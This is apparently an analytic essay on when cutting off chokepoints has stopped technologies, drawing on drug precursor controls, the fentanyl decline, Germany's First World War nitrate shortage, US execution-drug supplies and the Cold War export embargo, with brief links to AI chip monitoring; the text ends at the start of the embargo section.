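# When closing a chokepoint has stopped a technology, and when it has not

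## What a chokepoint is and what counts as stopping a technology

A chokepoint is an input, facility, actor or permission that a technology needs, that few parties control, and that is slow to replace. The word long referred to narrow sea passages such as the Strait of Hormuz, which in 2023 carried oil equal to roughly a fifth of world consumption. In *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power*, Wood (2026) extends the word to pipelines, chip factories, undersea cables, water supplies and payment systems, where many users depend on a single point.

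Governments, scientists and companies have tried to stop or slow technologies by closing chokepoints. They have withheld chemicals and machines, guarded uranium, refused building permits and declined to fund experiments. The results have been very uneven, and they now matter for AI policy too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, relies in part on monitoring the specialised chips that AI developers need.

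A supply chokepoint is on something needed to make a technology, such as a material, a machine or a producer. A deployment chokepoint is on something needed to use the technology once it exists, such as a licence, land, airspace or electricity. When a supply chokepoint closes, new production suffers but use continues, because a country that loses its supplier of machines keeps the ones it already owns. When the closed chokepoint is on deployment, as when a company loses its operating licence, the company keeps its designs and engineers and can start again if the government relents.

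Over longer periods, the difference between stopping deployment and stopping development shrinks. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, looked at nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberate cooling of the climate) and human challenge trials (in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine). Its paper *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* reports that limits on deployment also held back development. Manufacturers normally cut costs by building more units and learning from each, so a technology that few people are allowed to use stays expensive and unproven. The evidence is strongest for nuclear power and weakest for challenge trials.

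### What makes a chokepoint hold

An input is a chokepoint only if a few parties control it, and leading the market is not enough. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, puts the threshold close to monopoly. The United States buys only about 13% of the world's imports, so Brazil and China could still sell to most of the world despite its 2025 tariffs, and both set export records that year. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, add that leverage falls steeply just below total control. If a country controls 95% of an input, buyers have almost no other suppliers. At 85%, the outside supply is three times as large, and a determined buyer can begin to rely on it. After 2014, Russia built its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones, which they say partly explains the muted effect of the 2022 financial sanctions. They are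 writing about pressure on whole economies, but a single weapons or research programme needs far less of an input, so a small leak probably matters more there.

A chokepoint must also be slow to replace. Early in 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and American shelves emptied when China curbed exports. Within a year, Fishman notes, American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. China's market share, which had looked like a chokepoint, gave it leverage for only a few months. By contrast, a rare-earth mine typically takes nine years to reach production.

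The last property is that violations are visible. Neighbours and inspectors notice a nuclear reactor under construction, but AI Impacts point out that a data centre training a new AI system may look much like one updating a search engine. The Soviet Union signed treaties against biological weapons and went on developing them. Having few controllers or slow substitutes would not have helped outsiders who could not see into its laboratories. Violations tend to be easier to see when production is concentrated. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats chip monitoring as feasible largely because advanced chip manufacture is complex and centralised, so it would also forbid research into new ways of making chips that would escape tracking.

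Fishman's own list of properties includes asymmetry instead of visibility. Asymmetry means the controller can hurt the target badly while suffering little itself. China earned about $3.4 billion from rare-earth exports in 2024, while a 30% disruption to American supplies of one of those elements, neodymium, could cost the United States more than $600 billion. Asymmetry is better understood as a condition for keeping a chokepoint closed. A controller that loses heavily from its own embargo can still impose it, but will soon look for exceptions, as the United States did when it exempted most Canadian goods from its 25% tariff.

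Many real obstacles fail these tests. Wood gives the example of skilled workers. A shortage of them can slow an industry for years, but normally nobody can cut off the supply at a single point.

### Halt, delay and displacement

People who say a control worked can mean that it halted, delayed or displaced an activity. In a halt, the activity stops almost everywhere for as long as the control lasts. In a delay, it happens later than it would have without the control. In displacement, it stops in one place and continues in another, as when Italy banned nuclear power and France kept its reactors. Targets of a control usually escape it by substitution or diversion. In substitution, they replace the blocked input with another input, supplier or method. In diversion, goods sold for a permitted use or buyer end up with a forbidden one.

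Whether closing a chokepoint counts as a halt or a delay depends on which activity is meant. Ethics committees, whose approval researchers need before they experiment on people, rarely allow challenge trials. During the Covid-19 pandemic, nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the ordinary way. Challenge trials were therefore halted through the months when they would have mattered most. AI Impacts estimates that this delayed the vaccines by perhaps a month or more, and that many thousands of people died as a result. The committees were not trying to delay vaccines. They exist to protect research subjects, and by that standard they succeeded.

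Judging whether a control worked has to start with what the government imposing it wanted. Edward Fishman distinguishes economic measures meant to stigmatise a target, to weaken it, and to change its behaviour. In an interview, Goldman Sachs' *Edward Fishman on Economic Chokepoints* (2026), he describes American policy as moving from changing behaviour towards wearing rivals down. A delay is a success if the government wants only to preserve a lead, but a failure if it wants the technology never to exist.

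The aims can call for opposite policies. A government that hopes to deter an invasion by threatening to cut off chips should first sell the target many chips, so that the threat is frightening. One that hopes to weaken the target's army should stop selling now. Whether heavy sales count as a success therefore depends on the aim. Fishman complains that American officials rarely state their aim, which leaves outsiders to guess at the standard and lets officials choose a flattering one afterwards.

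Judging whether a control stopped a technology also requires estimating what would have happened without it. Some technologies stop because they cost too much or because nobody wants them yet, and people wrongly credit a control that was in force at the time. AI Impacts are unsurprised that no country has tried to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, since the damage from warming is still fairly modest, but the near-absence of research does need explaining. The opposite mistake is to dismiss a control because the technology eventually arrived, when it might have arrived ten years sooner without the control. Both mistakes come from comparing the outcome with the past instead of with what would have happened if nobody had imposed the control. Nobody can observe that alternative, and some claims about it are close to guesswork. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, for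 example, suggests that the Ming dynasty delayed colonialism worldwide by about 50 years when it stopped its treasure fleets in the early 1400s.

### How long a shortage lasts

Simple arithmetic, using invented numbers, shows why the same control can do serious damage in one case and have no effect in another.

Suppose users consume *u* units of an input a month and hold a stock of *S* units. A control cuts supply to a fraction *r* of normal, and a substitute will be ready *T* months after the control begins. Each month users draw *u*(1 − *r*) units from the stock to fill the gap, so the stock runs out after *S*/(*u*(1 − *r*)) months. The shortage starts then and lasts until the substitute is ready. If the stock would last longer than *T* months, there is no shortage.

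Take use of 100 units a month, a stock of 600, a control that cuts 60% of supply (so *r* is 0.4) and a substitute that needs 24 months. Users draw 60 units a month, empty the stock at month 10, and then get by on 40% of normal supply until month 24. An observer who checked in month nine would find no effect whatever and might well declare the control a failure. Small changes to the assumptions move the result a long way:

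| Change to the example | Shortage begins | Shortage ends | Supply during shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 10 | Month 24 | 40% |
| Control cuts all supply | Month 6 | Month 24 | 0% |
| Smuggling lifts supply to 70% | Month 20 | Month 24 | 70% |
| Users hold twice the stock | Month 20 | Month 24 | 40% |
| Substitute needs only 12 months | Month 10 | Month 12 | 40% |

A control that removed only a quarter of supply would cause no shortage here, because the stock would last exactly until the substitute arrived. Users who expect a shortage can also ration from the first day. Stock and remaining supply come to 1,560 units over the 24 months, or 65 a month, so users could run at 65% of normal for the full two years instead of falling to 40% for the last 14 months. Many activities that would stop at 40% could continue at a slower pace at 65%.

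Manufacturers use a more detailed version of this reasoning. In the Conference Board's *Find the Weak Link in Your Supply Chain*, the engineer David Simchi-Levi compares a company's "time to survive" the loss of a supplier's site with that site's "time to recovery". The company is exposed only if its time to survive is shorter. Ford's time to survive was a few days for some sites and more than 50 weeks for others. Simchi-Levi also found that suppliers gave optimistic recovery times because they knew Ford would not accept long ones. A government that has staked its policy on a chokepoint has the opposite temptation, to believe that the target will need many years to replace it.

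The model understates the harm to the target in one respect, because supply does not return to normal on the day a substitute is ready. *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (Mitch Daniels School of Management, 2026) describes Simchi-Levi's work with the car-parts maker Denso, which found that a ten-day interruption at a chip-wafer plant could take six to twelve months to recover from. The model also overstates the controller's advantage, in a more important respect, by treating *T* as fixed. Targets start looking for workarounds as soon as a control appears, and Fishman warns that tightening a control step by step therefore brings diminishing returns. A controller who threatens for a year before acting gives the target a year to build up stocks and begin work on the substitute.

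The United States had a shortage of this kind in the Second World War. Japan had cut off almost all American supplies of natural rubber by April 1942, according to Field (2025) in *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine*. The country could have prepared in three ways: a bigger stockpile (a larger *S*), latex from plants grown at home (a higher *r*) and a synthetic rubber industry (a shorter *T*). It had done little about any of them by the time of Pearl Harbor, so it could only cut consumption. Conant, Compton and Baruch (1942) reviewed the situation for the president in *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee* and warned of "both a military and civilian collapse". Roosevelt (1942) quoted this warning in *Letter to the Rubber Director and the Price Administrator* and confirmed that mileage rationing would cover the whole nation from December. By Field's account, the shortage reduced manufacturing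 productivity and put military capability at serious risk. It did not take the country out of the war, even though the cut was nearly total and the preparation poor.

### The trouble with lists of halted technologies

Collections of technologies that people chose not to build are useful, but their compilers picked the cases because the technology stopped, so the collections can't show how often controls succeed.

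Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, assembled one of the longest lists of possible cases of technological restraint. In online comments, he described a preliminary list of about 160 candidates, many of which still needed much more investigation. It included his subjective ratings of how strong the restraint was and how far it carried over to advanced AI. In his essay on the project, *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it, and sorts examples by cause. Some are long delays. English inventors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, and Japan's Tokugawa rulers banned firearms for 250 years. Others are abandoned plans, such as Edward Teller's plan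 for a ten-gigaton bomb.

Maas concludes that states and companies have held back more often than their interests would predict, and more often than people at the time expected. Past restraint came more easily where a project would take a long time, its payoff was uncertain, it had no profitable uses along the way and a single institution was in charge. He finds these features weak or missing in AI, so he is careful about applying his conclusion there.

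However, few of the essay's examples involve a chokepoint. Nobody withheld anything from the sawmill builders. Other projects ended because of cost, bureaucratic infighting or a change of fashion, though some of these causes are disputable. Maas attributes the decline of the early electric car to a taste for touring and to the masculine image of petrol engines, but poor batteries would explain it at least as well. His list is evidence that technologies can go unbuilt, but much weaker evidence that an outsider can cause this by closing off an input.

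AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has a narrower focus. It looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall on others. The researchers gather candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then choose a promising one and answer a standard set of questions about it. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three investigations completed by Jeffrey Heninger, on geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials. It also lists a larger number of plausible cases, from airships to fracking, that have not yet been studied. The estimated value forgone is $1 trillion to $10 trillion for Covid-19 challenge trials alone.

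From these three cases the group concludes that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when backed by enforceable rules, and that scientists have unusual influence while a field is young. Regulators also have an incentive to refuse, because they are blamed for approving something that goes wrong but hardly at all for refusing something that would have gone well. The main weakness, which the group acknowledges, is that the technologies were valuable to society but perhaps not to anyone in a position to act. An earlier vaccine would have saved many lives, but it is unclear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more from it, and if not, they had little temptation to resist.

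Heninger also writes in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that most of the historical evidence concerns global pauses of about 50 years. AI Impacts dates the start of resistance in the three investigated cases to between 1964 and 1974, and all three continue today. Fifty years is therefore roughly how long these cases have lasted so far, and they could end soon or continue for much longer.

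Neither collection can yield a success rate. Maas's list would look the same whether people had tried to stop 200 technologies and succeeded with 160, or had tried to stop 16,000 and succeeded with the same 160. We also can't tell from a list of successes what caused them. Even if every halted technology depended on a handful of producers, that would mean little unless the technologies that escaped control were less likely to depend on so few.

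Maas replies, in effect, that the bias runs the other way. Historians undercount restraint because failed arms control is memorable, while weapons that nobody built end up in footnotes. Clayton and colleagues describe a similar gap in the data on economic pressure, where the most powerful threats are missing because the targets give in before they are carried out. Both points are sound and mean that there are more successes than anyone has listed, but the number of attempts is still unknown. To estimate it, a researcher has to trace the outcome of every control of a given kind, including those that achieved nothing. Researchers have done this for controls on the chemicals used to make illegal drugs.

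## Cutting off an ingredient, from drug precursors to execution drugs

Illegal producers make methamphetamine, a synthetic stimulant, from precursors, which are chemicals that become part of the finished drug. In the United States in the 1990s, the main ones were ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, both ordinary ingredients of cold medicines. They looked like a chokepoint because a small laboratory can turn them into the drug, but making them takes a large industrial plant, so only a limited number of companies do it (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013, *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*).

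### The closures of 1995

In May 1995 US authorities closed two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the precursors going to methamphetamine producers. According to the Drug Enforcement Administration's *Methamphetamine Situation in the United States*, agents seized more than 25 tonnes of precursors from three companies between May and December of that year. One manufacturer's records showed that it had bought about 191 tonnes in the previous 17 months, and most of that went to traffickers.

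Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, treated the closures as a natural experiment. Because a government raid, rather than falling demand, had suddenly cut the supply, they could compare California's records from before and after and attribute an abrupt change to the raid with some confidence.

| Measure | Change after the closures | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Original level within 4 months |
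| Purity | From 90% to 20% | Close to the earlier level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Down 50% | Close to the earlier level within 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | Down 35% | Close to the earlier level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Down 50% | Close to the earlier level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55%. Hospital admissions for marijuana, heroin and cocaine did not change, which makes it unlikely that overall drug use was falling or that hospitals had changed how they recorded admissions. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial drop in property or violent crime, although many police forces had assumed that methamphetamine was driving both.

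Price was a poor guide to the shortage. It returned to normal after four months, while purity was still recovering more than a year later. Dealers were presumably selling a weaker product at the old price. An official tracking only the price would have concluded by the autumn of 1995 that the raids had achieved almost nothing, although hospitals were still admitting far fewer users.

The recovery came from suppliers who were already in business. In 1994 customs inspectors in Dallas had seized two shipments of ephedrine, totaling 5.7 tonnes, on their way to Mexican firms that did not exist. The Drug Enforcement Administration traced them to a consignment of more than 70 tons, made in the Czech Republic and sold through three Swiss brokers. Other large shipments came from India and China. Mexico had no chemical control laws at the time. The two American suppliers had a large share of the market,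 but suppliers in other countries could replace them.

American law had also left gaps. Congress first regulated these precursors as bulk powder in 1988, but exempted tablets and capsules under pressure from the companies that sold them. Within a month, agents found tablets at an illegal laboratory. Congress closed part of that gap in 1993, but further laws in 1996 and 2000 still exempted medicines in blister packs. Dobkin and colleagues write that each law pushed producers towards whatever remained unregulated.

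The 1995 shock is a poor basis for predicting the effects of ordinary enforcement. Dobkin and colleagues consider it one of the largest and most abrupt falls in drug availability in any developed country in 40 years, and most controls reduce availability much less. They therefore studied a more typical control, the limits that 35 states placed on shop sales of cold medicines between 2004 and 2006. These states usually capped purchases and moved the packets behind the counter. Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare those that had restricted sales with those that had not yet done so.

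The number of methamphetamine laboratories fell by 36%. Most of those that closed were small, so production fell by only about 25%. Prices, arrests, and positive drug tests in workplaces and hospitals showed no clear change, apparently because users bought methamphetamine made elsewhere. Displacing production to Mexico still benefited the states, because home laboratories leave behind toxic waste.

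### Fourteen successes in 37 attempts

*Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025), a systematic review, comes closer to giving a success rate than any list of halted technologies. It covers 26 quantitative studies, published between 2003 and 2023 and found by searching 13 databases. These studies evaluated 37 interventions in five countries, mostly new regulations. The review classifies 14 of the interventions as effective and 23 as ineffective.

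The kind of control seems to have mattered a great deal. Both closures of companies diverting chemicals worked, as did five of the ten wholesale controls, but only seven of the 25 retail controls did. Even the retail figure is generous, because it includes Mississippi's prescription requirement for pseudoephedrine, which counts as effective because it cut laboratory seizures by at least half but had no effect on the price of methamphetamine.

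The second closure came in 2007, when Mexican authorities shut down a pharmaceutical company. Admissions for methamphetamine treatment fell by 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas, and the share of Americans reporting use in the past month fell by 45%. Mexico banned the precursors altogether in 2008. The ban reduced treatment admissions in Mexico by 15% and had no visible effect in the United States, probably because the closure had already removed most of the supply that the ban would have cut off.

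One of the three reasons Giommoni and colleagues found for the failures is that some regulations covered chemicals that producers were not using. In 1989 the United States restricted the pure form of a chemical needed to make heroin. The price of heroin then rose by 93% and its purity fell by 40%, an effect that lasted two to five years. A 2005 rule extended the restriction to commercial mixtures containing the same chemical, but it did not change the market because few producers relied on mixtures. The rule may still have been useful because it closed off a substitute before producers needed it, a benefit that an evaluation based on market changes can't detect.

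Other controls aimed at small producers while large ones bought their chemicals elsewhere. This was the trouble with most of the retail limits.

In the remaining failures, suppliers found new sources or routes. When the Czech Republic tightened its rules in 2009, organised groups brought in precursors from neighbouring countries that had not. After Canada introduced controls in 2003, methamphetamine in the United States became purer for a time, as Mexican producers took over the market. In a 2023 study included in the review, Freylejer and Orr found that retail controls more than doubled the cost of producing the drug in the United States. Imports then rose from about 60% of the market to between 75% and 85% in areas near the Mexican border, which prevented most of the expected price increase. Freylejer and Orr still found that prices rose by 30% or more, whereas an earlier study by Dobkin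 and colleagues found no increase, so the displacement may have been less complete than the earlier study suggested.

When controls on methamphetamine precursors worked, their effects typically lasted between four months and two years. The effects of controls on heroin and cocaine precursors lasted longer. The reviewers suggest this is because heroin and cocaine producers can't move their production sites as easily and have fewer substitute chemicals. The most striking effects followed a 2006 US regulation on a chemical used to process cocaine. The price of cocaine doubled, past-year use fell by 32%, and these effects had hardly faded seven or eight years later.

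That result deserves some suspicion. The United States was regulating its own trade in a chemical that producers in South America used, and it seems surprising that they failed to find another source in seven years. Giommoni and colleagues themselves call for extraordinary evidence and suggest checking European prices, which a real shortage should also have affected because every country's cocaine comes from South America. Nobody seems to have done this. James Cunningham, whose team reported the cocaine effect, was lead author of about eleven of the 26 studies, which makes independent confirmation more important.

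The review has other limits. Twenty of the studies are American and 23 concern methamphetamine. In seven, there was a high risk that an unrelated event had affected the outcome. None of the studies looked closely at how strictly officials enforced the rules, so it is unclear whether the effects came from the regulations themselves or from their enforcement. The latest intervention dates from 2010. Since then chemists have designed new precursors to fall outside the law, so a success rate of 14 in 37 is probably too high for a control introduced today. Researchers also evaluate only some controls, perhaps the more prominent ones, so the rate is based on an incomplete set.

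### Did fentanyl run short?

None of the 26 studies covers fentanyl, the synthetic opioid responsible for most American overdose deaths. Deaths from synthetic opioids rose more than 25-fold in 15 years, to 76,000 in 2023. They began to fall in the middle of that year, and by the end of 2024 the annual rate was down by more than a third. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) proposes that the trade suffered a major disruption, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions". If precursor controls caused that disruption and the fall in deaths, they have saved tens of thousands of lives.

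The evidence for a fentanyl supply shock is indirect, since traffickers do not report their output. *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock* (Petrova, 2026) summarizes the main evidence. The average purity of seized fentanyl powder fell from about 25% in 2023 to 11% by the end of 2024, as one would expect if dealers were diluting a scarce product. Police seizures fell by 37% between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024. In July 2023, Reddit users began complaining of a "drought".

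The argument also draws on a comparison with Canada. Mexican groups supply the United States with finished fentanyl, while Canadian traffickers largely make their own from imported precursors. A war between Mexican cartels or a crackdown at the American border should not have reduced deaths in Canada. But Canadian deaths also began to fall in the third quarter of 2023, which points to a cause common to both supply chains, and both depend on Chinese chemicals.

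It is much less clear that China's government was responsible. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to cooperate on drugs in November 2023, several months after deaths had begun to fall, and little is known about what China did before then. Peter Reuter, one of the paper's authors, told Stobbe (2026), in *Overdose deaths in U.S. have been dropping for over 2 years*, only that "we thought we could make a case". Midgette and Reuter (2026), in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, acknowledge the doubts about timing and respond by citing a government assessment that many Mexican producers were having difficulty obtaining precursors. The assessment describes 2024, so it helps explain why deaths kept falling but does little to explain why the decline began.

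Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026) present the main scientific challenge in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*. They reasoned that if purity determines deaths, deaths should have risen while purity was rising. Between July 2022 and September 2023, the national purity figure doubled, from 12.8% to 25.8%. Over the same months, the fentanyl death rate fell by 45% in the Midwest, 20% in the Northeast and 15% in the South. It rose only in the West, by 9%.

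They then repeated the exercise with two statistics that can't plausibly cause overdoses, consumer price inflation and consumer sentiment. Both correlated more strongly with overdose deaths (0.63 and −0.73) than fentanyl purity did in the original paper (0.37). Many things rose during the pandemic and fell after it, so a similar rise and fall is weak evidence of cause. In 2023 and 2024 the Drug Enforcement Administration also temporarily concentrated its testing on large wholesale samples, which are purer than what users buy, so some of the change in measured purity may reflect which samples chemists tested. The Canadian evidence is also less consistent than the *Science* paper suggests. In Toronto, deaths peaked around the beginning of 2021, while purity stayed high until early 2024.

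This critique weakens the evidence for a shortage more than it shows that there was none. A poor national measure of purity would fail to predict regional deaths even if purity mattered a great deal locally, and Dasgupta and colleagues accept that it may. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions*, which does not depend on police samples, reports lower fentanyl levels in the urine of people entering treatment. That suggests users were taking less fentanyl, though it can't show whether they had cut down or their dealers had diluted it.

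The rival explanations also have weaknesses. Naloxone, a medicine that reverses overdoses, became available without prescription in 2023, but Midgette and Reuter find that the share of ambulance calls in which somebody had already given it rose only from about 16% to 20%. Prescriptions of buprenorphine, a treatment for addiction, hardly changed. They give more weight to the spread of xylazine, a veterinary sedative that dealers add to fentanyl, because its side effects seem to have frightened some users into taking less. They also point out that deaths from stimulants without fentanyl stayed roughly level, which suggests a cause specific to fentanyl. Reuter is defending his own paper here, but the point is fair.

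Other explanations for the fall in overdose deaths concern the number of users. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* cites falling opioid prescriptions, which introduced fewer people to the drugs, and models from 2021 and 2022 that had predicted a decline. Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal of the University of Pittsburgh argue that the pandemic, including the government payments that gave some users money for drugs, pushed deaths above a long-run trend to which they have since returned. They also think the pandemic may have killed many of the people at highest risk, leaving fewer to die later, according to the Cato Institute. But Friedman, Palamar and colleagues (2026) found in *US overdose mortality saw first drop below the Jalal-Burke exponential growth curve* that deaths in 2024 fell well below that trend, so a return to it can't fully explain the decline.

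A simple shortage also doesn't easily explain how long the decline has lasted. Post (2026), in *The Deceleration That Refused to Die*, counted 33 consecutive months of falling overdose death rates up to February 2026, from 33.7 to 20.1 per 100,000 people. That is longer than methamphetamine shortages normally last, even though India and other countries can also supply fentanyl precursors. Perhaps those precursors are unusually hard to replace, but it seems likelier that a shortage began or deepened the fall and that other causes have kept it going. The case reasonably supports the view that upstream controls can matter, but it does not demonstrate that China's restrictions succeeded.

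### Germany without Chilean nitrate

Drug traffickers mostly got around precursor controls by finding another seller of the same chemical. Germany had no other seller during the First World War, so it had to manufacture a replacement.

Explosives and fertiliser require nitrogen in a chemically usable form, and before the First World War the richest source was the nitrate deposits of the Chilean desert. Germany, the largest customer, imported about 750,000 tonnes in 1913. The British naval blockade ended that trade in August 1914. German planners had expected a short war and built up no reserve for a long one. By the autumn the army was running seriously low on ammunition.

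The alternative had only just reached industrial production. The chemist Fritz Haber showed in 1909 that he could make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and a team under Carl Bosch at the chemical company BASF spent four years scaling up his process. Their factory opened at Oppau in September 1913, eleven months before the war, and could produce roughly 7,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year. That was a small fraction of what Germany had been importing from Chile, and it came as ammonia for fertiliser, whereas the army needed nitrate.

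In September 1914 Bosch promised the government that BASF would convert ammonia to nitrate on an industrial scale, and its Oppau plant was doing so by May 1915. The government then financed a much larger plant at Leuna, in central Germany, beyond the range of French aircraft. Construction began in May 1916, and the plant shipped its first ammonia in April 1917. By 1918 the two plants were producing about 100,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year, more than ten times the capacity at the start of the war.

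The full substitute took nearly three years, and Germany could easily have lost the war in the meantime. It relied at first on other sources of nitrogen. The army captured stocks of Chilean nitrate in the port of Antwerp, coke ovens yielded ammonia as a by-product, and the cyanamide process, which was older and used more power, could expand quickly. Together these provided more nitrogen than Haber's method in the first half of the war. The government also gave the army priority over farmers, whose supply of nitrogen fertiliser fell by about half. Harvests shrank, and by the winter of 1916–17 people in the cities were hungry, although the blockade of food imports and a shortage of farm labour also contributed.

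The blockade therefore did real damage, but it hurt the food supply more than shell production. In terms of the shortage model, Germany had a small stock and a substitute that was closer to ready than its enemies realised. In 1909 that substitute was still a tabletop apparatus, and if the blockade had come then, Germany might have had to fight with only the nitrogen it could get from coke ovens and cyanamide.

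Britain had used a chokepoint that belonged to a third country, Chile, and had helped to destroy it. The war gave governments everywhere a reason to build synthetic nitrogen plants, and by the 1930s these had taken most of the world market, a lasting loss for Chile.

### Execution drugs

In the United States, companies have mostly controlled the supply of execution drugs to state governments. Until 2010, nearly every state with the death penalty used the same sequence of three drugs, beginning with the anaesthetic sodium thiopental. Only one American company, Hospira, made it. The states used tiny quantities and had never thought much about where the drug came from.

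The shortage began by accident in 2009, when Hospira stopped producing thiopental because of a problem with a raw material. By the following year, several states were postponing executions. Hospira planned to resume production at a plant in Italy, but the Italian authorities demanded a guarantee that the drug would not be used in executions. The company could not give one and left the market in January 2011. Some states had meanwhile imported thiopental from a wholesaler operating out of a driving school in London, until Britain restricted such exports in November 2010.

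Oklahoma switched to another barbiturate, pentobarbital, in December 2010, and other states soon followed. Lundbeck, the Danish company that made it for the American market, objected and in July 2011 barred its distributors from selling it to prisons. That December the European Union began to require an export authorisation for both drugs, to prevent their use in executions. Prisons were a negligible part of the manufacturers' business and supplying them brought terrible publicity, so refusing cost almost nothing. This is the asymmetry Fishman describes, and it helps explain why the companies have kept refusing for so long.

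The states then turned to compounding pharmacies, which had less to fear. These pharmacies mix medicines to order, usually for individual patients, and federal regulators supervise them less closely than they do manufacturers. South Dakota used pentobarbital from one in October 2012, and Texas did the same a year later. Protesters could target the pharmacies once their names became known, so legislatures hid the names. Between 2011 and 2018, thirteen states passed laws making information about executions secret. An execution programme needs only a few doses a year, so one willing pharmacy can supply a whole state.

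States without such a pharmacy tried midazolam, a common hospital sedative. Prolonged executions in Ohio, Oklahoma and Arizona in 2014 led to lawsuits and pauses, though the Supreme Court allowed the drug in 2015. In 2016 Pfizer, the last large manufacturer from which states could openly buy execution drugs, blocked sales of its products for that use. In April 2017 Arkansas scheduled eight executions within eleven days because its midazolam was about to expire, but courts stopped four of them.

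Nitrogen gas took the longest to come into use. Oklahoma authorised it as a method of execution in 2015, but nobody had used it, and officials had to write a procedure and defend it in court. Alabama carried out the first nitrogen execution in January 2024. By the end of 2025, Alabama had carried out six more and Louisiana had carried out one. Several gas companies have refused to supply prisons with nitrogen for executions, but it has many producers, and the refusals have not stopped Alabama.

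The number of executions in the United States fell for years after the shortage began, and then rose steeply:

| Year | Executions | Year | Executions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 52 | 2018 | 25 |
| 2010 | 46 | 2019 | 22 |
| 2011 | 43 | 2020 | 17 |
| 2012 | 43 | 2021 | 11 |
| 2013 | 39 | 2022 | 18 |
| 2014 | 35 | 2023 | 24 |
| 2015 | 28 | 2024 | 25 |
| 2016 | 20 | 2025 | 47 |
| 2017 | 23 | | |

Executions had nearly halved from their 1999 peak of 98 before anyone ran short of thiopental, so we can't simply credit the drug companies with the further fall from 52 in 2009 to 20 in 2016. Juries were also imposing fewer death sentences, down from more than 300 a year in the mid-1990s to fewer than 120 by 2010. Murder had become less common, more states offered life without parole as an alternative, and exonerations had made prosecutors and jurors more cautious. Several states abolished the death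 penalty.

Texas changed drugs and suppliers several times but never had to stop executions for lack of drugs. Its executions still fell from 24 in 2009 to 7 in 2016, a drop of 17 out of a national drop of 32. More than half of the national decline therefore happened in a state where the shortage did not limit executions. The pandemic did much to lower the national figures for 2020 and 2021, which would have been lower still if the federal government had not executed 13 people with pentobarbital in six months.

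Most of the recent increase in executions came from a political decision in Florida, where the governor signed more death warrants. The state had execution drugs throughout. It went from one execution in 2024 to 19 in 2025, which accounts for 18 of the 22 additional executions nationwide. New supplies and methods made a difference in other states.

The effect of the shortage is clearest in individual states. South Carolina carried out no executions between May 2011 and September 2024. Its drugs had expired in 2013, and officials said they had made more than 1,300 contacts looking for replacements. In May 2023 the legislature passed a law to conceal suppliers' identities. Four months later the state had pentobarbital, and executions resumed after the courts settled a separate dispute about methods. Ohio has executed nobody since July 2018. Governor Mike DeWine has repeatedly postponed executions,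 citing the risk that drug companies would retaliate by refusing to sell the state medicines for its hospitals and other patients.

### How long the substitutes took

| Blocked input | Substitute | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Methamphetamine precursors from two US suppliers, 1995 | Other suppliers, including foreign ones | 4 months by price, 18 months by purity |
| Cold medicines from shops, 2004–06 | Methamphetamine made in Mexico | Too short to show in drug use |
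| Chilean nitrate, August 1914 | Nitrate from synthetic ammonia | 9 months to first output, nearly 3 years to large scale |
| Thiopental, 2010 | Pentobarbital | Less than a year |
| Manufactured pentobarbital, July 2011 | Compounded pentobarbital | 15 months in the first state, 12 years in South Carolina |
| Execution drugs generally, from 2010 | Nitrogen gas | More than 13 years |

Targets of a cutoff recovered fastest when somebody was already selling a replacement, as with pentobarbital and Mexican methamphetamine. Germany took longer because it had to build an industry, but it had a working factory, an experienced team and a government willing to pay almost any price.

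The longest delays came mostly from the need to find a willing supplier, change the law or win in court, rather than from technical difficulty. Compounding pentobarbital was no harder in South Carolina than in South Dakota, and Alabama needed no new invention to use nitrogen. With few executions each year, state officials were also under much less pressure to hurry than Germany's generals. The control held for more than a decade in South Carolina because suppliers feared exposure, but failed within months once the state could promise them secrecy.

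## Denying machines to a rival state through the Cold War embargo

Machines are harder to withhold than ingredients. Methamphetamine producers use up a shipment of ephedrine and need another, but a factory can run one good machine tool for years, and its engineers can take it apart and try to copy it. A government that wants to deny machines to a rival therefore has to stop nearly every sale. The United States and its allies tried to do this to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994 through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom).

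### How CoCom worked

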